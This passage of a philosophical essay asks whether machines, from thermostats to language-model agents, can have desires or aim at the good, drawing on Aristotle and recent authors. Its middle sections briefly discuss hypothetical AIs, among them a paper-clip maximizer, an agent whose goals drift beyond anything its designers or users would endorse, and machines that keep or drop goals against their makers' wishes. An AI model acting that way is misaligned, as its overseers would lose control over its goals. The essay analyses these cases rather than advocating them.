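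### What perception cannot supply

These difficulties rule out some versions of the claim that desire is what matters for agency. Desire cannot produce movement by itself, and it is misleading, at least on Aristotle's account, to say that robots perceive and lack only desire.

A narrower claim survives, namely that no amount of detection gives a thing an end. For a thing to move itself toward or away from something, as an animal does, something must attract or repel it. This holds for the dogs and the liver whether or not perceiving always comes with appetite. Someone who thinks that a camera literally sees can accept this claim, and so can someone who thinks that only animals see. They disagree only about whether the camera lacks perception as well as desire.

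Desire matters more than perception in explaining why animals move, but perception may matter more in other respects. Henchey (2016) argues in *Happiness as a Natural and Ethical Goal in Aristotle* that Aristotle made the use of the senses the highest goal of an animal's life. On this view, animals aim at the best life open to their kind, not merely at survival and offspring. A duck would then fly to the pond because it desires something there, but the ultimate purpose of its flying and feeding would be to live a life of perception. The two claims are compatible because the first is about particular movements and the second is about the animal's life as a whole.

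### AlphaZero and the origin of new desires

Many modern philosophers also hold that information cannot give a thing an end, without appealing to pleasure or pain. They often compare beliefs to a map and desires to a destination. A more detailed map makes a destination easier to reach but does not provide one. Jebari and Lundborg applied this idea to machines in *Artificial superintelligence and its limits*, written before today's general-purpose agents existed. Their main example is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play chess better than any human.

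The argument that desire matters more than perception for agency depends on what philosophers call "direction of fit". A belief is supposed to fit the world, while a desire is satisfied when the world comes to fit it. A farmer who believes it is raining has to give up that belief when he sees a dry field, but a farmer who wants rain can go on wanting it without making any mistake. Jebari and Lundborg conclude that the world can confirm or correct a belief but not a desire. A new desire has to come from desires the agent already has, or from an outside influence such as a programmer or natural selection.

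Jebari and Lundborg call a desire "productive" to the extent that it can direct behavior in diverse situations. A rabbit's hunger is productive because, together with the belief that there is salad nearby, it gives rise to a desire to eat that salad, and elsewhere it would give rise to a desire for something different. This is close to Aristotle's example of the thirsty animal that sees a drink. AlphaZero's desire to arrange pieces on a digital board into a winning position is much less productive. The program can derive from it a desire to advance a particular pawn, but no desire concerning the world beyond the board. Jebari and Lundborg point out that if it wanted to win chess matches in general, it would try to persuade people to play against it.

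On their account, a desire can give rise to narrower desires but never to one more productive than itself. AlphaZero could therefore become better at chess without limit and never start to want anything else. They use this to argue against a scenario described by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a specialized system becomes a general agent as it improves itself. They do not deny that people could build a general agent. A system that started out aiming to produce as many paper clips as possible would have a very productive desire, and it might learn chess if it thought beating AlphaZero would get it more paper clips.

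Jebari and Lundborg use the modern definition of desire as a disposition to act, and they do not require any experience. They credit even a thermostat with a very narrow desire, which is to switch on the air conditioning when its thermometer reaches a certain reading. It has no desire about how warm the room is, so it will never close the blinds on a sunny day.

Jebari and Lundborg use the same approach to answer an objection based on a computer game described by the physicist Max Tegmark. A program earns points when its character rescues sheep, and a wolf can kill the character. The program learns to keep the character away from the wolf, which Tegmark took as a sign that it had acquired a desire to preserve itself. They reply that it has only learned which sequence of moves gives the highest score, and that it would not avoid a different predator in the same maze. Whether they are right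 about the other predator depends on how the program was trained, since one that had met many kinds of predator might well avoid a new one. But the test is a good one, because a desire for self-preservation should affect behavior in more than one situation.

They also consider whether a machine that acts in the physical world might be different, such as an automatic lawn mower that learns that sticks jam its blades and comes to want to remove the tree that drops them. They doubt it, because such machines usually follow much narrower rules than their behavior suggests. Their example is a Roomba that turns at a random angle whenever it bumps into something. Its owner sees it cleaning a room, but the rule doesn't involve whether the room is clean.

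Aristotle would agree that knowledge does not set an end, since a person can know medicine and treat nobody. But he would have reason to question the claim that new desires come only from old ones. A child who tastes honey for the first time may want more of it. Jebari and Lundborg could say that the child already had a general desire for pleasant food. On Aristotle's account, the child would need only a natural ability to enjoy sweet things. Tasting the honey would then give rise to the desire, so in this sense the world does supply it. This does not help the case for AlphaZero, which shows no sign of enjoying anything, but it suggests that a machine may need a capacity for pleasure, rather than a broader desire, to acquire new desires.

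The claim that narrow desires never lead to broader ones is also doubtful. A man who starts saving to buy a boat may become a miser who wants money for its own sake, and money affects far more of his decisions than the boat did. Jebari and Lundborg could reply that he must have had broad desires all along, such as a desire for security. That may be true of the miser, but they would have to show it is true of every such case.

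Today's language-model agents can write software and plan trips, so they are far more general than AlphaZero. Their training only appears to be a counterexample. It begins with predicting the next piece of text and produces a system that will attempt almost anything a user types, but text deals with almost every subject, so the task was never narrow in the way that chess is. The system also did not derive its broad dispositions from a narrow desire of its own. Developers chose the text, the later tasks and the reward, and a learning algorithm changed the system to suit them.

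Jebari and Lundborg allowed for this kind of process. They described natural selection as a sort of outside programmer of animals, and thought a similar process could make machines more general, though slowly unless researchers guided it. Researchers do guide modern training this way, so its results are consistent with their argument. No one has produced a general agent by training AlphaZero on more chess.

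Their reassurance has held up less well. They thought that limiting the creation of general agents was realistic and that people were likely to build one only on purpose. Several companies then deliberately built general-purpose agents. The argument that such systems will not arise by themselves is little reassurance when people are trying to make them.

When a user types "find a cheaper supplier", the agent acquires a new goal by reading a sentence. Jebari and Lundborg have a good explanation of why the information alone does not supply this desire. Training has already given the agent a broad disposition to carry out instructions, and the sentence makes that disposition specific, much as seeing salad does for the rabbit's hunger. A spell checker processes the same sentence but acquires no such goal, because it lacks the disposition. But hunger also makes the salad pleasant to the rabbit,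 while the agent's disposition can meet their definition of a productive desire simply by working in many situations, even if no supplier ever appears good to the agent.

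## The purposes of artifacts, and goals given from outside

The agent that looks for a cheaper supplier gets its goal from a user and its readiness to follow instructions from its developers. Aristotle's contrast between natural things and products of craft seems to support the view that the goal belongs to those people and not to the machine, but how strongly it does so depends on what "from outside" means.

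### What a bed lacks

In the *Physics*, Aristotle separated things that exist by nature from things that exist from other causes. Animals and their parts, plants, and the simple bodies (earth, fire, air and water) exist by nature. Each has within itself a source of moving and of staying still. "Moving" here includes growing, shrinking and changing in quality. A bed has no such source insofar as it is a bed. A bed pushed off a balcony falls because it is heavy, as a log would.

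The source of change also has to belong to the thing because of what the thing is. Aristotle's example is a doctor who cures himself. The skill that cures him is inside him, but being a patient did not give him that skill, and most patients lack it. So a source of change can be inside a thing without being part of its nature.

Aristotle also discussed a thought experiment by Antiphon, a fifth-century BC writer. If someone planted a bed and the rotting wood sent up a shoot, the shoot would be wood, not a bed. Antiphon concluded that wood is the bed's real nature and that its arrangement as a bed is incidental. Aristotle thought that a thing's form is its nature more than its matter is, because a human being comes from a human being, whereas no bed comes from a bed.

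A robot vacuum cleaner resembles the bed in some ways. It falls downstairs because it is heavy, its battery wears out because of the chemicals in it, and it does not produce other vacuum cleaners. But it steers around a chair because it is a robot vacuum cleaner, and a lump of the same plastic and metal would stay where it was. So the reasoning that shows a bed has no source of movement of its own does not show the same about the robot.

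Aristotle wrote in the *Physics* that if the art of shipbuilding were in the wood, the wood would produce ships by nature. A robot vacuum cleaner's controller is a little like this, since it puts a cleaner's know-how into the material. But the know-how for making the robot stays with the manufacturer, and Aristotle wrote that no product of craft contains the source of its own production.

### How artifacts depend on making and use

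Papandreou (2023), in *Aristotle's Building Blocks in the Physics*, argues that having a skilled maker is not what makes something an artifact, though artifacts usually have one. She separates how a thing came about from how it behaves afterwards. A farmer may plant and tend an olive tree, but the tree then grows as olive trees do, so it is a natural thing that had some help from craft. A swallow builds its nest by nature, but the nest has no source of behavior of its own.

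Papandreou applies the same reasoning to theriac, an ancient drug with dozens of ingredients. It would almost certainly never come about without a skilled maker, but she counts it as natural because, as a uniform mixture, it has powers of its own. Even if a divine craftsman made the whole world, as in Plato's *Timaeus*, animals would still be natural beings.

On this account, artifacts depend on something outside them both to exist and to work. A house exists because people built it, and it gives shelter only if people live in it and replace the broken tiles. Aristotle observed that the user's knowledge guides the maker's. A helmsman knows what shape a helm should have, while the person who makes it knows which wood to use and how to work it.

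Occasionally a thing can serve a purpose without having been made for it. Aristotle mentioned a tripod that falls and happens to land on its feet, so that it serves as a seat. Later commentators changed the example to a stone that takes on the shape of a seat as it falls. Papandreou counts the result as a real seat, though nobody made it. She also holds that artifacts have ends in the full sense, which suggests that giving shelter is part of what a house is. A robot vacuum cleaner therefore has an end, but if it is an artifact, it lacks a source within itself for pursuing that end.

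Papandreou recognizes that machines are a difficult case because they can move by themselves and so seem to have an inner source of change. She replies that they are clearly artificial because they got this ability from whoever constructed them. This reply fits badly with the rest of her account, on which an animal made by a divine craftsman would be natural because of how it behaves. If that is right, getting an ability from a maker cannot be enough to make something an artifact. A better reason for calling the vacuum cleaner an artifact is that it depends on people to empty it, repair it and want clean floors. But dependence is a matter of degree, since a sheep also depends on people to shear it and treat its feet.

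Being set going by something outside it doesn't make the vacuum cleaner an artifact either, since animals also depend on outside causes. In Book VIII of the *Physics*, Aristotle wrote that animals move themselves only from place to place, and that even this is not self-motion in the strict sense. He attributed their growth, breathing and digestion, which continue during sleep, to their surroundings and the things that enter them. Like Corcilius and Gregoric, Papandreou concludes that a self-mover's motion can depend on outside causes. Only the first mover of the universe, which Aristotle considered divine, is independent of everything else.

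### Aristotle's self-moving devices

Aristotle knew of machines that seem to move by themselves, and he compared living things with them several times. In chapter 7 of *On the Motion of Animals*, he compared animals to puppets, whose cables pass one small movement on to many parts, and to a toy cart. A child pushes the cart straight ahead, but it runs in a circle because its wheels are unequal in size.

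An animal's build shapes its movements in the same way, but the movements start differently. Someone has to release the puppet's cables or push the cart, while an animal starts moving because it has perceived or imagined something it desires. A robot falls somewhere between the two, since a sensor reading can start it when nobody is nearby.

In *De Anima* I.3, Aristotle criticized Democritus for explaining animal movement too mechanically. He compared Democritus's theory to a story in which the legendary craftsman Daedalus made a wooden statue of Aphrodite move by pouring quicksilver into it. Aristotle objected that the soul moves an animal through some kind of choice or thinking.

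In *Generation of Animals* II.1, Aristotle used puppets to explain how an embryo can go on developing after the father has done his part. Someone has to touch a puppet only once to set off its first part, and the other parts then move in turn because each already has the power to do so. A process can therefore begin outside a thing and continue inside it.

This comparison holds only until the animal has come into being. Aristotle thought that the animal then makes itself grow, whereas a puppet runs through its movements and stops until someone sets it up again. Like the animal, a trained language model goes on working after its developers have finished with it. But it does not feed itself or build its own body, so in this respect it is closer to the puppet.

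In *Politics* I.4, Aristotle imagined tools that could do their work on command, or even see for themselves what needed doing. He mentioned the statues of Daedalus and the tripods of Hephaestus, which in Homer enter the assembly of the gods by themselves. If shuttles could weave and picks could play the lyre in this way, he wrote, master craftsmen would need no assistants and masters would need no slaves. Papandreou thinks that for Aristotle such living statues could not exist, but Aristotle still described them as tools. A tool could work without supervision, or anticipate what its owner wants, and still serve the owner's purposes.

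A tool's purpose is given from outside, but that does not settle whether the tool can have desires. In the same chapter, Aristotle, who defended slavery, calls a slave a living tool. Slaves plainly had hunger, anger and hopes of their own, and they kept these desires even though their masters forced them to serve other people's ends.

### Does autonomous AI blur the line?

Cooper argues in *Examining Aristotle's Substance* that recent machines make the distinction between artifacts and natural substances harder to maintain. For Aristotle, a substance is a thing that exists in its own right, such as a particular horse, whereas the horse's color exists only as the color of something. On the traditional view, artifacts are not natural substances because they cannot act independently. A wind-up toy, for example, moves only because someone has wound it.

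Cooper points to AI systems that carry out tasks with very little human input, and to xenobots, tiny robots that researchers make from frog cells and that can reproduce. Neither originally comes about by nature, but Cooper thinks both have the inner source of motion that Aristotle required. Cooper therefore proposes a spectrum between artifacts and natural substances, along which AI systems may move as they develop.

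The xenobots are weak evidence for this, because their parts are alive. They reproduce by pushing loose frog cells into clusters, which become new xenobots, and the cells owe their basic powers to the frog. Antiphon's bed would be a similar case if it sprouted. Papandreou does not discuss Cooper, but we can use her distinction between origin and behavior to explain xenobots without a spectrum. Xenobots, like the olive tree, can be natural things that exist with the help of craft.

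AI agents made of software are a harder case, since they have no living parts. Cooper says that a fully autonomous AI would not rely on the existence or operation of anything else. No present system comes close, because a language-model agent needs a data center, electricity and people to maintain both. An animal also depends on air and food, but it finds the food itself. Cooper also defines autonomy as the level at which we might consider a thing an independent agent, so calling AI systems autonomous already assumes much of what the argument is supposed to establish.

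Cooper's argument has some force against Papandreou's treatment of machines. When an agent works through a long programming task with nobody watching, it seems strained to say that nothing inside the agent is a source of what it does. But granting that the machine has such a source doesn't settle whose goal its behavior serves.

### Three ways for a goal to come from outside

Someone who says that a machine's goal comes from outside may be talking about who caused the machine to have the goal, who sets its content and can change it, or who benefits when the machine reaches it. Lauzon (2023), in *Instrumental Relations in Aristotle’s Intrinsic Teleology*, separates the location of the cause from the question of who benefits. Sharpness makes a knife better, for example, but only in relation to the person who makes or uses it, because the knife doesn't benefit from cutting. A frog's development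 has its cause within the frog and also benefits the frog. Who controls the goal is a third question, and the three questions can have different answers.

| | Cause of the goal | Control over the goal | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrow | The archer | The archer, until the arrow leaves the bow | The archer |
| Thermostat | The manufacturer and whoever sets the dial | Whoever sets the dial | The people in the room |
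| Sheepdog | Breeding and training | Mostly the shepherd | The shepherd, and to some extent the dog |
| Child brought up well | Nature, parents and teachers | The parents at first, then increasingly the child | The child and other people |
| Language model trained to a published character | The developers and the writers of the training text | The developers, and users within limits | Users and developers, and the model only if something can be good for it |

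The arrow example comes from Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian. He argued in the *Summa Theologiae* that things without knowledge regularly reach good ends, and that they can do so only if a being with knowledge directs them, as an archer directs an arrow. Lauzon reports that recent scholars consider this kind of view foreign to Aristotle, who did not explain nature by the intentions of a designer.

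Aquinas held that God gives creatures their natures, so their inclinations are their own, while an archer forces on an arrow a movement that is no part of its nature. Without this distinction, a growing oak would have its end from outside just as the arrow does. He called the inclination that a thing has simply because of its form "natural appetite", such as fire's tendency to rise. Natural appetite is much wider than Aristotle's appetite, since it requires neither awareness nor pleasure. Animals also have desires that depend on what they perceive.

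An engineer can give a machine a more lasting tendency than an archer gives an arrow. A thermostat keeps responding to temperature for years, and its responses come from its structure, so one could say it has something like a natural appetite for 20 degrees. It would then be comparable to fire, which rises by nature, but still very different from a dog, whose desires depend on perception.

Once an arrow has left the bow, neither the archer nor the arrow can change its course. Similarly, a machine that kept its goal despite every attempt to change it would be out of its makers' control, but it would not have set that goal for itself.

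The sheepdog is the hardest case for the view that a goal from outside cannot be one's own. Breeders shaped its urge to circle and gather, a trainer taught it the commands, and the shepherd decides which field the sheep go to and gets most of the benefit. But many sheepdogs strain to get at the flock as soon as they see it, and they appear to enjoy the work. The dog desires to herd even though the goal comes largely from outside in all three senses.

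### Human ends come from outside too

Human beings also get their goals from nature and upbringing. Nobody chooses to become thirsty, and a girl whose parents teach her to share did not choose her parents or what they taught her. If an outside cause were enough to make a goal someone else's, no human or animal would have a goal of its own. The fact that engineers caused a machine's goals is therefore not enough to show that the machine has no desires.

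Someone could object that developers can retrain a model whenever they like, whereas a child whose parents decide much of what she aims at can grow up to question what they taught her and live differently. This difference is real, but it has more to do with freedom than with desire. A prisoner whose jailers control every hour of the day still wants to eat, and a dog can desire its dinner without having control over its ends. Such control may matter for the kind of agency that only adult humans have.

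Who benefits also does not settle whether something has a desire. A father who sits up with his sick son wants the boy to get better for the boy's sake, and he has this desire even if he gains nothing himself.

An outside origin therefore does not prove that a system lacks desires, but it can remove a reason for thinking that it has them. The archer's desire to hit the target explains where the arrow goes, so we need not suppose that the arrow wants anything. The shepherd's desires do not explain the sheepdog's work in the same way, because the shepherd has to use what the dog already likes, fears and wants to chase. A dog with no interest in sheep may be useless however clear the commands are. The thermostat is like the arrow, because its makers did not have to rely on any likes or fears it already had.

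### Upbringing and training

Aristotle's account of moral upbringing also begins with what the learner finds pleasant and painful. In Book II of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he wrote that people become just by doing just things and brave by doing brave things. Nature gives us only the capacity for these virtues, which we acquire by habit. He added that a stone cannot learn to rise, even if someone throws it into the air ten thousand times. A good upbringing teaches children to enjoy the right things and to be pained by the wrong ones. A boy who at first shares his toys only because his parents praise him may come to like sharing.

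Developers can describe the character they want a language model to have, publish the description, and train the model until its answers fit. Anthropic does this with a document it calls a constitution. Developers often train the model by reinforcement learning, with ratings of its answers as the reward. This training is closer to habituation than to throwing a stone, because repetition leaves a lasting disposition that the model can apply to questions that were not in its training.

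The resemblance is weaker when it comes to pleasure. Praise works on the boy because he already likes it, and the habit then changes what else he likes. A learning algorithm uses ratings to adjust the numbers inside the model directly, which would work just as well if the model felt nothing. A child's brain also changes without the child directing the process, so direct adjustment does not prove that the model feels nothing, but the success of the training is not evidence that it feels something.

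The model's character also has outside sources other than its developers. Noller (2024), in *Extended human agency*, points out that the text people publish carries their intentions and purposes into the data AI systems learn from. Someone who posted advice about a leaking tap may have unintentionally contributed a little to how a model helps people today. Noller concludes that we should see AI as an extension of human agency, neither a mere tool nor a humanlike agent of its own. This describes much of how people use these systems, but it does not exclude desire, since a shepherd could equally call his dog an extension of his own reach, and the dog has desires.

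### Do the goals of AI systems belong to people?

Popa, in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, argues that AI systems can pursue goals by themselves, but that the goals remain those of their designers. Popa's main example is a program that monitors a user's mental health. It learns to recognize warning signs that nobody listed in advance, and it may choose to overestimate the risk of self-harm when the evidence is unclear. That choice makes sense because the designers wanted people in distress to seek help. Popa regards any further goals the program sets itself as sub-goals that serve the ones in its design.

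Popa contrasts this with animals, whose goals of survival and reproduction belong to a wider biological framework. Popa thinks that even if scientists created artificial organisms that reproduced, we would explain the organisms' offspring by the aims of the research project. For instance, the scientists might have let the organisms multiply because it was cheaper than building each generation from scratch.

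Popa is mainly concerned with responsibility, and here the argument is persuasive. In one example, a robot toy learns to run around an apartment and injures a child. Blaming the toy would be pointless, and it makes sense to ask what the designers meant it to do and why they did not make it safer. But the example also raises a difficulty, because nobody wanted the toy to collide with children. If training gives a machine a tendency that its designers did not intend and would have rejected, they caused the tendency, but it is odd to call it their goal.

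The argument also does not settle whether machines can have desire. Popa holds that only more advanced agents, such as human adults, act in pursuit of their own goals, and that an animal may be unable even to represent the goals of survival and reproduction. By that standard, a hungry dog walking to its bowl is not pursuing its own goal in the full sense, but for Aristotle it clearly has a desire. A machine could therefore fail Popa's test and still have appetite, if it had whatever else appetite requires.

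*From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* (2026) takes nearly the opposite view. It argues that the newest AI agents no longer just carry out purposes that people give them, because they evaluate and revise their goals as they work. The paper calls this "synthetic teleology", meaning goal-directedness that engineers build into a system, and describes it with a formula:

G(t+1) = f(G(t), S(t), Δ(t), E(t))

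G(t) is the system's goal at a given time, S(t) is the situation as the system represents it, Δ(t) measures the mismatch between the two, and E(t) stands for constraints such as safety rules and time limits. The function f takes these four inputs and returns the next goal, G(t+1). In the paper's example, an agent's first goal is to write a survey of agentic AI in finance. It finds few articles on the subject, computes a large mismatch, and changes its goal to a general survey of agentic AI with a section on finance.

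Popa could reply that the agent has only replaced one sub-goal with another. Its larger task was to produce a useful survey for whoever asked for one, and it revised the topic to serve that task better. A learning thermostat does something similar when it lowers its own target because everyone has left the house. People also built the function f, and the paper describes the safety and ethical requirements as human-specified.

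The paper has a stronger case about control. It argues that designers' intentions start a system off but cannot fully determine its eventual goals, because users, institutions and the system's own revisions also affect them. If an agent revises its goals many times over a long task, the last goal may be one nobody chose or foresaw. Popa's account of sub-goals works less well the further the agent's goals drift from anything its designers or users would endorse.

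But a goal does not play the role that desire plays in an animal just because it has drifted away from human control. The paper uses a system's "own objective" to mean a goal that works as an internal control variable, and compares it to the setpoint in a control system. A thermostat also has a setpoint, though it cannot rewrite it in words. The paper states that having such a goal does not imply consciousness or subjective desire, and describes these systems as operating "as if they possessed intrinsic goals".

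The paper also proposes to measure purposiveness from a system's records, partly by checking whether the system's revisions reduce the mismatch between its goal and its situation. A system could do well on this measure by giving up easily. If it failed to write a survey and changed its goal to writing a title page, which it had already done, the mismatch would disappear. Other measures in the paper, such as whether the revisions improve the quality of the work, would detect some of these cases. But in practice, a person would usually have to decide what counts as an improvement.

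### Could a machine give up its final goal?

More radically, a machine might change the final goal that all its sub-goals serve. In *Fully Autonomous AI*, Totschnig (2020) opposes what he calls the "finality argument", which he finds in the work of Bostrom and others. According to this argument, a rational agent judges every possible action by how well that action serves its final goal. Giving up the goal would make the agent less likely to achieve it, so the agent will never abandon it. An AI that started out making paper clips would go on making them however intelligent it became. Cooper treats this argument as a serious objection to calling AI autonomous, because it implies that a machine can never escape the purpose its creator gave it.

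People sometimes change their deepest aims, as when someone gives up a political cause to devote herself to her family. Defenders of the finality argument reply that evolution left humans with competing drives, so most of us never had a single final goal. Totschnig accepts that this may explain some cases, but thinks that people also change direction because their view of what is valuable has changed.

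Totschnig's first argument against finality is that what a goal requires depends on how the agent understands the world, which changes as the agent learns. In an example Totschnig takes from the philosopher Steve Petersen, an AI that makes paper clips uses up all the paper and all the people who could clip it. The bits of bent wire it makes might then no longer count as paper clips, and if the AI decides that they don't, it has a reason to stop long before that point. More precise wording does not remove the problem, because technical terms rest on scientific theories that may turn out to be wrong. Someone ordered today to collect phlogiston, a substance that chemists once believed in, would have to decide what the order could mean.

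This argument has become more relevant since 2020. Totschnig contrasted future general systems with machines such as self-driving cars, whose goals and picture of the world stay fixed while they operate. Language-model agents receive tasks in ordinary words and have to interpret them every time. Their makers cannot foresee every interpretation and so have less control over the content of the goals than the finality argument suggests.

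Totschnig goes further and counts such reinterpretation as the agent deciding its own goal. That seems too strong. A clerk who misunderstands an order may do something his employer never intended, but he is still trying to carry out the order.

Totschnig's other argument, which he considers decisive, is about whether a goal is worth pursuing. He holds that an AI with a general understanding of the world would also understand what goals are. It would know that a goal has authority only if some value or principle supports it, and it would adopt only goals that seemed valid given the values it recognized. It would not keep making paper clips just because someone had once told it to.

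The argument is weakest where it assumes that an AI that understands its goal has no justification will drop it. On Aristotle's account, thought does not move anyone to act without desire. An AI might correctly conclude that nobody has any use for more paper clips and still keep making them, unless it also desired to do only what is worth doing.

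## The difference between serving a function and aiming at the good

A machine that keeps making paper clips nobody needs may be doing what its makers built it to do. But it aims at paper clips in Aristotle's sense only if they appear good to it. People easily miss this difference because they use the word "aim" for both missiles and students.

### A knife, a plant, a dog and a person

A knife has a function, which its makers and users give it. Left in a drawer, it does nothing toward cutting anything.

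A plant has an end of its own. Boyle and Lavin (2010), in *Goodness and Desire*, point out that we can explain one thing a plant is doing by something larger it is doing. It is budding, for instance, because it is growing a new leaf. A cat likewise crouches because it is stalking a bird. Rain may water the garden, but it does not fall because it is watering the garden. Boyle and Lavin also hold that a thing with goals of its own belongs to a kind whose activities keep one another going, as roots supply leaves with water and leaves supply roots with sugar. A rosebush that fails to flower in season is doing badly as a rosebush, whatever the gardener wants.

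But the rosebush has no desire, since sunlight is good for it without seeming pleasant to it. So a thing can have its own end and still desire nothing. Boyle and Lavin explain this difference using Aquinas's contrast between natural appetite and animal desire, which depends on perception.

A dog that smells a sausage on a picnic blanket goes after it because the sausage appears pleasant to it. The dog's nature makes it like meat, but only perception can direct it to this particular sausage. Boyle and Lavin add that an animal can be aware of something that is good for it without being aware that the thing is good.

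A person can pursue what she judges good even when it is unpleasant. A woman training for a marathon gets up at five in the morning to run in the rain. She can also weigh the marathon against other things she cares about and give it up if she decides it isn't worth it. Aristotle's "wish" is a desire of this kind.

The pattern of explanation that fits the plant and the cat seems to fit machines too, which complicates the comparison. Boyle and Lavin mention a clothes dryer that is shaking because it is running its spin cycle. They set this example aside because the shaking is not a means to completing the cycle or a part of it. But a dryer also heats its drum because it is drying clothes, and the heating is clearly a means to drying them. If the dryer has no goal of its own, the reason must be that it fails their other requirement, since nothing a dryer does helps to keep dryers in existence.

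### What "appears good" means

Aristotle held that the object of desire is either the good or the apparent good. In *De Anima* III.10 (IntraText), he reasons that thought is always right, while desire and imagination can be right or wrong, so what moves an animal may only seem good. Antifreeze tastes sweet, for example, and a dog that finds a puddle of it may lap it up and die. Only the apparent good can explain why the dog drinks, because nothing in the puddle is good for it.

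In *Nicomachean Ethics* III.4, Aristotle applied the distinction to wish and found a difficulty on each side. Suppose a man wishes to ruin his brother and wrongly thinks this good. If people can wish only for what is really good, then he is not wishing for anything, which is absurd. If people simply wish for whatever seems good to them, then nothing is by nature an object of wish, and different people will have contrary objects of wish. Aristotle concluded that the real good is the object of wish without qualification, while each person wishes for what seems good to him. He compared this with food, since what is wholesome for a healthy body may not suit a sick one. A good person sees correctly what is good, but most people go wrong because of pleasure, which seems good when it is not.

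A dog has no concept of goodness, so it is harder to see how anything could appear good to it. Aristotle's answer was again pleasure. In *De Anima* III.7, he described feeling pleasure or pain as a way of responding through the senses to what is good or bad as such. On this account, the antifreeze appears good to the dog through the dog's enjoyment of the taste, not through a conclusion the dog draws afterward. Bathwater can likewise feel hot to a baby who has no concept of temperature.

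The philosopher Sergio Tenenbaum similarly treats desires as appearances of the good, according to a review of his book *Appearances of the Good* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, and he attributes them to animals and infants as well as adults. A stick half under water looks bent even to someone who knows it is straight. If desires are like this, a cigarette can look good to a smoker who knows it is bad for him.

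For the apparent good to explain why an animal pursues something, it has to be something in the animal that comes before the pursuit and could exist without it, as when a dog on a leash smells a sausage it cannot reach. If a thing appeared good to an animal simply whenever the animal pursued it, then "the dog drank because the antifreeze appeared good" would mean only that the dog drank because it drank.

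### Three tests

One way to tell whether a thing is aiming at the good or only serving a function is to ask whether anything can be good or bad for the thing itself. A sharp edge is good for the cook, not the knife, but water is good for the rosebush. People can desire things that do them no good, as the father of the sick boy did, but he still passes the test because things can go well or badly for him. The rosebush also passes, so passing is not enough for desire.

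Another test is whether the thing can be mistaken about the good or can only work badly. A knife can be blunt and a rosebush can be diseased, but neither can be mistaken. The dog in the garage was mistaken about the puddle, although its tongue was healthy and its liking for sweet things was normal. A fruit tree that blossoms in a warm week in February and then loses its flowers to frost is unlucky, not mistaken. People say the warm weather fooled the tree, but the warmth did not appear to it in any way. So anyone who uses this test needs an independent reason to think that things appear to the dog and not to the tree.

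The remaining test is whether the apparent good explains the movement. The knife moves because the cook's hand moves it, and the rosebush's leaves turn because light affects their growth. But we can't explain why the dog crossed the garage without mentioning how the puddle smelled or tasted to it, or why the runner got up without mentioning what she thought was good about running.

A thermostat fails all three tests. A warm room is good for the people in it, but a cold one does the thermostat no harm. A working thermostat hung above a lamp may read 22 degrees in a room that is at 17 and leave the heating off, which is a kind of error, but about the temperature rather than the good. If a guest accidentally sets the dial to 30, it is the guest who has made a mistake about what would be good. Finally, a reading below the setting fully explains why the heating comes on, so we don't need to suppose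 that warmth appears good to the thermostat.

A chess program comes closer to aiming at the good, because it can do something much like pursuing an apparent good that is not a real one. A simple program looks a few moves ahead, scores each position that could result, and plays the move that leads to the best score its opponent cannot prevent. Suppose it looks four moves ahead, captures a rook, and loses to a checkmate on the fifth move. It has not malfunctioned. It took the rook because it gave a high score to a position that was in fact lost. If it had looked one move further, it would have lowered the score and played something else.

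But the scores concern only what helps to win. The program can be wrong about whether taking a rook helps it win, but it doesn't evaluate whether winning is good. A programmer could reverse one instruction so that it picked the lowest-scoring moves, and it would then lose just as effectively. Rewiring a dog's brain might make it run away from sausages, but presumably because they would then smell bad to it. Many chess programs also have a beginner's level, where they play weak moves so that a child can beat them. At that level, the program's function may be to lose. The program is no better off for fulfilling its function at either level.

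These tests are not entirely neutral, because some philosophers think that getting what one wants is itself good for one. If they are right and the program wants to win, then winning is good for it, so it would be circular to argue that the program has no desires by assuming that nothing is good for it. Boyle and Lavin avoid this circular argument because they derive what is good for a thing from the kind of thing it is rather than from what it wants.

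The test of explanation has a similar limit, because showing that a machine's workings explain its behavior does not prove that nothing appears good to it. A complete account of the dog's nerves might also seem to explain its behavior without the pleasant taste, just as the temperature reading and the setting explain what the thermostat does. Aristotle could reply that the bodily change and the desire are matter and form of a single thing, so the two explanations do not compete. Someone who thinks that the chess program has desires can say the same about its circuits and its wish to win. The case for the dog is stronger for other reasons, such as its evident pleasure and its likeness to us.

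### Anscombe and the saucer of mud

Philosophers call the modern descendant of Aristotle's claim about the object of desire the "guise of the good". The broad form of the thesis is that people desire whatever they desire as good in some way. A narrower form is only that people see some good in what they do intentionally. Dua-Ansah (2022), in *Against the Guise of the Good*, sets out the argument for the narrower form before attacking it. The argument is that someone who acts intentionally understands why she is acting. If she understands why, she has reasons that justify the action to her, and if she has such reasons, she sees the action as good.

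The best-known modern defense is in the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). Lenman (2005) notes in *The Saucer of Mud, the Kudzu Vine and the Uxorious Cheetah* that one of her examples was wanting a saucer of mud. If a man says he wants one, people will ask what for. He might answer that he is going to pot a seedling in it, or that he likes how mud feels between his fingers. Either answer makes sense of what he said. But if he insists that he wants it for nothing and finds nothing attractive about it, his listeners will wonder what he means by "want".

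Fives (2024), in *Whether Akrasia Is Simply an Error in Practical Reasoning*, quotes Anscombe's claim that it is "fair nonsense" to want a thing but not want it for anything. She thought that "What for?" questions come to an end when the person describes what is desirable about the thing. For example, if a man pays the grocer's bill to settle his debts, and settles his debts because that is just, it would be odd to ask him "What for?" again.

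"Good" here means good in some respect to the person who wants it, not necessarily morally good. Fives discusses Anscombe's example of a dying Nazi who wants to spend his last hours killing Jewish children because he thinks it a fitting end for a Nazi. His desire is monstrous, but he sees some good in what he wants, and for Anscombe that is all that wanting requires.

Anscombe also held that the basic sign of wanting is trying to get, which involves moving toward a thing and knowing, or at least believing, that it is there. A robot that finds mud with a camera and scoops it into a saucer does something like both. But if someone asks what the robot wants the mud for, the natural answer is that a geologist needs samples, which is a fact about what the geologist wants.

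The saucer of mud example shows that such a desire would puzzle other people, but not quite that nobody could have it. Boyle and Lavin accept the thesis but also object to defending it with examples. They think intuitions about cases show at best how people use the words "desire" and "good", so the thesis needs an argument based on what action is.

### Velleman's and Setiya's objections

The American philosopher David Velleman thinks that desire aims at something other than the good. Velleman (1992), in *The Guise of the Good*, begins by comparing belief with fantasy. A woman who daydreams about having won the lottery treats it as true for a while, but she is not trying to get the facts right. Checking her bank balance would soon end a belief that she had won, but it need not spoil the daydream. Belief aims at the truth in the sense that it changes with the evidence.

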